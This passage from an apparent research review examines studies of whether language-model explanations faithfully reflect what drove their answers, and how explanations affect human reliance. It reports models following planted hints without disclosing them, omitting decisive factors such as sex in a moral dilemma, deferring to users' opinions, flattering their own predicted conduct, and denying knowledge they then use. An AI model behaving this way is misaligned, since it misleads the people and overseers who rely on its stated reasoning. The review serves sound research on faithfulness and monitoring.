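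The last experiment tested whether a silent explanation could carry the influence of the hint. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written with the hint present, and put it after the same question without the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the *indirect effect* is

p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, reasoning written without the hint).

This value was reliably above zero for the professor's opinion in all three models and all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

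The hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. An explanation that leaves out the hint leads a reader to expect the same answer without it, which is always wrong in these cases. The explanation is therefore misleading even if it is called "incomplete", though Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of it false.

The sampling experiment adds little support. If a model mentions the hint at random in 13% of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in 16 explanations is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. Zaman and Srivastava take the contrast between rising and flat curves as evidence against random mentions, but random mentions at different rates would produce the same contrast. Also, most users read only one explanation.

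The indirect effect is better evidence, but it shows only that the hint influenced the answer through the text, not that the text disclosed this influence. A model may write a one-sided case for the professor's answer, which may then lead it to that answer. Claude's invented cosine, described in the previous section, passed on the user's suggestion in the same way.

The measurements are also noisy. The model that checked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of those that people had marked, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on explanations that contained no hint-related words, and reached the same conclusions.

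It is still unknown whether an explanation that doesn't mention the hint draws on it internally. Eftekharizadeh looked for such a link inside three models, and every promising result failed its control. In the strongest case, altering what seemed to be the model's internal record of the hint had a large effect, but the same procedure with scrambled hint labels produced 61–76% of that effect. Other methods might still find a link.

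### Simulatability gain

Instead of planting a cue, researchers can ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts how the model will answer a related question. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The improvement is the *simulatability gain*:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation.

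An observer who is already right 95% of the time can't improve much, so the normalised version divides the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation).

Suppose a model judges whether patients have heart disease, and an observer predicts its verdicts on 100 similar patients. The observer gets 70 right without explanations and 79 right with them. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 30%. If the explanations had lowered the score to 67, the normalised gain would be −10%, meaning the explanations were misleading on balance.

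Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced the normalised version because researchers learn nothing from hint tests when a model ignores the hints. They report that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore the usual cues, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test still works on many models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that all eleven models it covers sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, though some did so more than ten times as often as others. They rarely did this with complex hints, except for Qwen3.5-122B.

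Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The questions came from real records on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and bank marketing, and from a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In most sets, paired cases differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five other models, acting as observers, made predictions for 7,000 pairs.

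Explanations helped for every model. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain from 11% to 36.5%, so explanations corrected at most about a third of the observers' mistakes.

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to another family. The table gives the normalised gains.

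| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. But the other model's explanations gave 88–95% of the benefit, so a different model could infer from the question and the answer most of what an observer learned.

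Explanations misled all five observers in about 6–9% of cases for the larger models and in 15% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained, without mentioning sex, that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men again.

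The gain is low partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas.

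### When people make the predictions

People seem to benefit less than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 participants yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of each question. For example, a variation of "Do all birds fly?" might be "Do some birds fly?" Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

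With the explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, which is about 15 more correct predictions in 700 and could well be chance. But the explanations made people much surer of their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose far more for two language models that made the same kind of prediction, by about 31 points for the weaker and 15 for the stronger.

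The participants' notes help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the variation. When the variation changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss, participants had no basis for a prediction. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so a participant expected the model to judge police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction.

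### Training models to mention influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the prediction test into a training method. With cues, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question once with a cue and once without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
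3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write reasoning that leads to correct predictions, and less likely to write the kind that misled the simulator.

One user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat her husband's doughnut, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, gave other reasons and answered "no". After training, it argued that most people would answer "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". The method lets a reader see that the model deferred to the user, but doesn't stop a model from deferring.

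On a set of logic problems, the simulator detected 12% of the cue-driven answers before training. After training, it detected 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Prompts that asked for faithful reasoning or described the test helped less. In a comparison on Qwen3-235B, training led to a score 25 points higher than the best prompt did.

The improvement was much smaller, about two points, on related questions without a planted cue. On two of the four sets, even that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to these questions.

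It also failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts measured this with

√(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

The score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A model trained this way learns to report the kinds of influence it has practised reporting, so when it doesn't mention another kind, that is no better evidence than before that the influence was absent.

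### Self-descriptions that would fit any model

A user might skip the experiments and ask the model how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that the reply contains very little information specific to that model. They used nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They measured the rate in many situations, such as different exam subjects, and asked the model to predict the rate in each.

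| Prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of what other models predicted about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

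The last row has an unfair advantage because an average of several predictions is less noisy than one. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, so they fitted other models almost as well. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not clearly better than smaller ones.

Asking a model about itself made the predictions more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A user who can't measure a model's behaviour directly may therefore do better to ask what capable AI agents would do in the situation.

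These results seem to contradict *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the two studies asked models for different things. Mayne and colleagues had models explain one decision and tested the explanation on similar cases. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a forecast of how often something happens across many conversations, which a model may have no way of observing. The studies also partly agree, since Mayne and colleagues found that explanations of single decisions were nearly as useful when another model wrote them. A list of reasons can therefore help a reader predict an answer without containing any inside knowledge of how the model reached it.

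### When the named reason is not the one that mattered

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the main reason models gave for their choices with what the choices revealed. In one task, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The ratings always involved a trade-off between these attributes. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

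From 400 such problems, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. If d is the difference between the two drugs on an attribute and β is the weight of that attribute, the probability p of choosing drug A follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

The attribute whose β × d most favours the predicted choice counts as the main reason. If safety has a weight of 1.5 and drug A is one level safer, safety contributes 1.5. If efficacy has a weight of 1 and drug A is two levels more effective, efficacy contributes 2 and is the main reason, even though safety has the larger weight.

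Across eight versions of four models and three subjects, the formula predicted 80% of the models' new choices. The attribute the model named matched the formula's main reason only 61% of the time.

The 61% is hard to interpret on its own. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, its main reason favours the drug that the model rejected, so a match is very unlikely even if the model's stated reason is accurate. But a model could also match the formula fairly often by chance, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen drug and it could name one of those at random. Disagreement was also most common when two attributes mattered almost equally.

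More convincing evidence comes from 314 cases in which the model named one attribute as the reason for its choice and the formula identified another. The model changed its choice 59% of the time when the researchers deleted the ratings for the formula's attribute, and 36% of the time when they deleted the ratings for the attribute the model had named. The named attribute often had some influence, but the formula was better at identifying the more influential one.

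### Facts that a model claims not to know

A list can also leave out a fact because the model denies knowing it. This is a problem in finance, where analysts test a model's forecasting by asking it to predict past events. If the model remembers what happened, the test measures its memory. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* whether a model's statements about what it knows could rule this out.

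The researchers collected 2,226 US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. They first asked a model to choose the right value from a few options. In a separate question, they asked it to choose a value again, this time together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". To make lucky guesses less likely, they measured accuracy only on the Federal Reserve decisions and on facts where repeating the previous month's value would be wrong. They weighted the Federal Reserve decisions so that always choosing "unchanged" wouldn't help. Guessing would score about 27%.

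| Model | Right answers | Facts it claimed to know | Right answers on facts it disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |

For example, GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the exact figure of $55.51. Its disclaimers were somewhat informative, since it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know. But among the facts it said it didn't know, it was still right on 75% of those about events up to September 2024, where the researchers found that its knowledge ended, and on 33% of those about later events.

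This doesn't show that GPT-5 was hiding anything. The model may be able to recognise a share price among four options even when it can't recall it. That would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. The disclaimer may therefore accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether the fact influenced the answer.

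Analysts often tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. When Qian and colleagues did this, the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. If an analyst then asks for the facts behind a "forecast", the model might list interest rates and past earnings but omit the remembered result. Every listed fact could be true, and the forecast would still not be evidence of skill. The safest remedy is to test the model on events that happened after the latest ones it can be shown to know about.

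Smaller models had the opposite fault. Two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters labeled roughly 70% of the facts as known, but got only 36–37% right.

### Testing what a list implies

Users can run a small version of these experiments on any answer that matters. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse Maria Lopez a loan, and lists two facts: she earns £24,000 a year, and she missed two payments last year. The list implies that the model would also refuse Mark Lewis if he had the same record. It also suggests that the model would look more kindly on Lopez if she had missed no payments. To test both predictions, the bank can:

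1. Change something that the list treats as irrelevant, such as the applicant's name, the order of the options or a remark from the user.
2. Change a fact that the list does include, such as the missed payments.
3. Ask about each version in a new conversation, and repeat it about ten times, because answers vary from run to run.
4. Compare the answers, and then the lists.

If the model refuses Lopez nine times out of ten and Lewis two times out of ten, something about the name affected the decision and the list left it out. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. A gap of six refusals to four could easily arise by chance, so it would not be evidence that the name had an effect.

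The lists can differ even when the answers agree. If the model rejects both applicants but cites missed payments for Lopez and low income for Lewis, at least one of the lists is probably incomplete. Differences are easier to spot if every prompt specifies the same format and number of facts.

If the model still refuses Lopez with a perfect payment record, the missed payments may not have mattered, or her income alone may have been enough for a refusal. The bank should try changing both facts together before it concludes that the list was unfaithful.

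For a factual question, the quickest test is to add a wrong guess, such as "I think it's Houston", and see whether the answer changes. If it does, it is safer to leave opinions out of future questions, because their effect may not appear in the model's list of facts.

These tests can find only the influences that someone thinks to vary, and the most obvious ones to test are not always the right ones. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes in sex, race or age. A bank that varied only the applicants' names could fail to notice that a model mentions income but misdescribes how income affects its answers.

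## Showing the statements to people who must judge the answer

Most people will decide whether to believe an answer by reading it and the facts listed with it, rather than by running experiments like the one on Maria Lopez's loan. The list helps them only if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it just makes every answer more convincing, it leads to *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

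### Explanations and links to sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did this with 308 US adults. They preregistered the experiment, recording the design and planned analysis before collecting any data. Each question had two possible answers, as in "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" So that participants would need help, the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

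Each participant answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Four of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know how many. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. ChatGPT had written the explanations for both right and wrong answers. They were paragraphs rather than lists of atomic statements, but they also gave facts to support the answer. The links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate.

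| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because people tend to get these questions wrong. Explanations made them more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers by almost nine points, which cancelled most of that benefit.

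The best display depends on how often the model is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, participants got 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 52% with both. If the rates in the table held for a model that is right 90% of the time, participants would get 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. But someone who accepted every answer from that model would be right 90% of the time, so a display for a very accurate model has to help people catch errors without leading them to reject many right answers.

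### Opened sources and contradictory explanations

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a source found the right answer 37% of the time and accepted the wrong one the other 63%. Those who had not opened one found the right answer 24% of the time. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of this gap may reflect how careful they were.

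Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

The contradictions arose by chance in ChatGPT's text and affected only three questions, so those questions may have been easier for some other reason. Most people still accepted the answer when the explanation gave them enough to reject it, and the 70% is only slightly below the 73% for wrong answers with no explanation.

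### Explanations tied to the evidence

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system labelled each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty. Half the labels were wrong. Participants could open two extracts from the evidence in the same window, then choose to use the AI's prediction or to "do more research".

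One group saw an explanation that quoted the extracts to justify the verdict. Another saw an explanation of which parts of the evidence made the system more or less certain. The third saw only the verdict and how certain the system was.

| Group | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
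| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that contains a later version of the study, reports a separate test for wrong predictions. If explanations had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed in that test would arise about 31% of the time.

The explanations may still have done harm. The explanation of the verdict raised the use of wrong predictions by 4.0 points, and Kim and colleagues' explanations, when shown without sources, raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6. With about 70 people in each group, the true effect of the verdict explanation could be anywhere from roughly a fall of 4 points to a rise of 12, so the two studies may not disagree.

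If there is a real difference, several features of the designs could explain it:

- **Access to the evidence.** In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened both extracts for every claim. Reading an extract in the same window takes less effort than following a link.
- **The content of the explanations.** These explanations quoted the evidence, so a reader could compare the two. Some participants reported finding errors in the AI's logic this way.
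- **The choice on offer.** Participants who doubted a prediction could ask for more research. Those who doubted Theta had to commit to the opposite answer, which probably made them more likely to go along with it.
- **The questions.** Kim and colleagues had picked questions on which people's own guesses were usually wrong.

Easy access to the evidence seems the most likely explanation, but every group had the extracts, and confirming it would take a group without them. Participants followed the AI 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they did not. Both figures combine right and wrong predictions, so the difference may show only that participants were more cautious when they used the evidence.

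The explanations also had a drawback, because some participants apparently read them instead of the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every extract, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

### Evidence or someone else's conclusion

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly compared showing people evidence with showing them an AI's explanation. The 162 participants checked details, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had only an AI's explanation.

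The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the study's figures for overall acceptance and accuracy, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Seconds per correct judgment | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
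|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI's explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, and the differences were not significant. Accuracy alone would not have shown that people who saw the AI's explanation accepted more than twice as many errors.

Explanations can help people catch errors on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When they saw a language model's explanation, they agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 48% of its wrong ones, compared with 63% and 28% when they saw only the answer. Explanations may have helped because LSAT questions test reasoning from a text the reader has in front of them, so the reader can check each step.

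*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied the opposite situation, in which people can't check the answer. High school graduates saw very hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74% and of wrong ones from 54% to 58%. With arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance.

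### Choosing what to show

These results suggest several ways to present a list of facts. Some have more support than others, and none of the studies tested them all together on a short list of atomic statements.

**Judges should see the evidence beside each statement.** Researchers have partly tested this. Irons and colleagues got results that favour short passages over an AI's explanation, but they showed passages for a whole answer, not for each statement. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It describes a system that splits an answer into claims, matches each claim to evidence from scientific papers, and marks claims without a match. The system also lists relevant claims the answer left out.

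In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers edited AI-written drafts, once with the system and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail, but did not change the drafts significantly more. The amount of editing doesn't show whether they corrected the errors, so PaperTrail may have helped in ways the study didn't detect. Participants also found the interface cluttered. An interface that shows two or three facts, each with one sentence of evidence, should be easier to use, though that is an inference.

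**People should see the verifier's verdict, but only after the evidence.** This order is an inference from Irons and colleagues, who showed that people defer to what they believe is a second AI's check. A verifier that searches for evidence independently should make fewer mistakes than an AI told to justify the answer, but people may be just as likely to accept its mistakes. Seeing the evidence first gives them a chance to disagree.

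The label should also state what the verifier checked, as in "the cited page supports this statement". People may misread a vaguer label. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the response was right, and others took it to be the share of the response that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer. The researchers then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's response with various labels for confidence or sources. The labels slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct.

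It makes sense to mark statements that the check can't decide, because a reader may assume an unmarked statement has passed. PaperTrail marked unsupported claims, but nobody has tested the effect of the marks separately from the rest of the system. People may also treat "no evidence found" as "false". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without sources. The label could therefore add that the statement may still be true.

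Kim and colleagues propose highlighting contradictions, but did not test this. Their results suggest that flags might help, since participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even without a flag. A flag that only warned of a possible inconsistency would leave the reader to find it. For the question about Brazil, a more specific flag could be "213 million is about half of 430 million, but the answer is 'more than two thirds'".

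**The list is better described as support for the answer**, though this advice is also untested. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations to be at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. A heading such as "Facts that support this answer" avoids implying this, unlike "How the AI worked this out".

**Readers should record their own judgment before they see the answer.** Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. Warren and colleagues list it among the ways to reduce over-reliance and trace it to a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which looked at other AI-assisted decisions. None of the experiments described here compared people who answered first with people who did not, so its value for lists of facts is an inference.

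In a variation on this method, the reader sees the listed facts and the evidence, answers the question from them, and only then sees the model's answer. Someone who read that Brazil has 213 million of South America's 430 million people would probably answer "no" before seeing Theta's "yes". If the reader can't answer from the facts, the list may be missing a premise. The variation works only if the facts don't contain the answer, and the reader needs the option to reply "I can't tell" instead of guessing.
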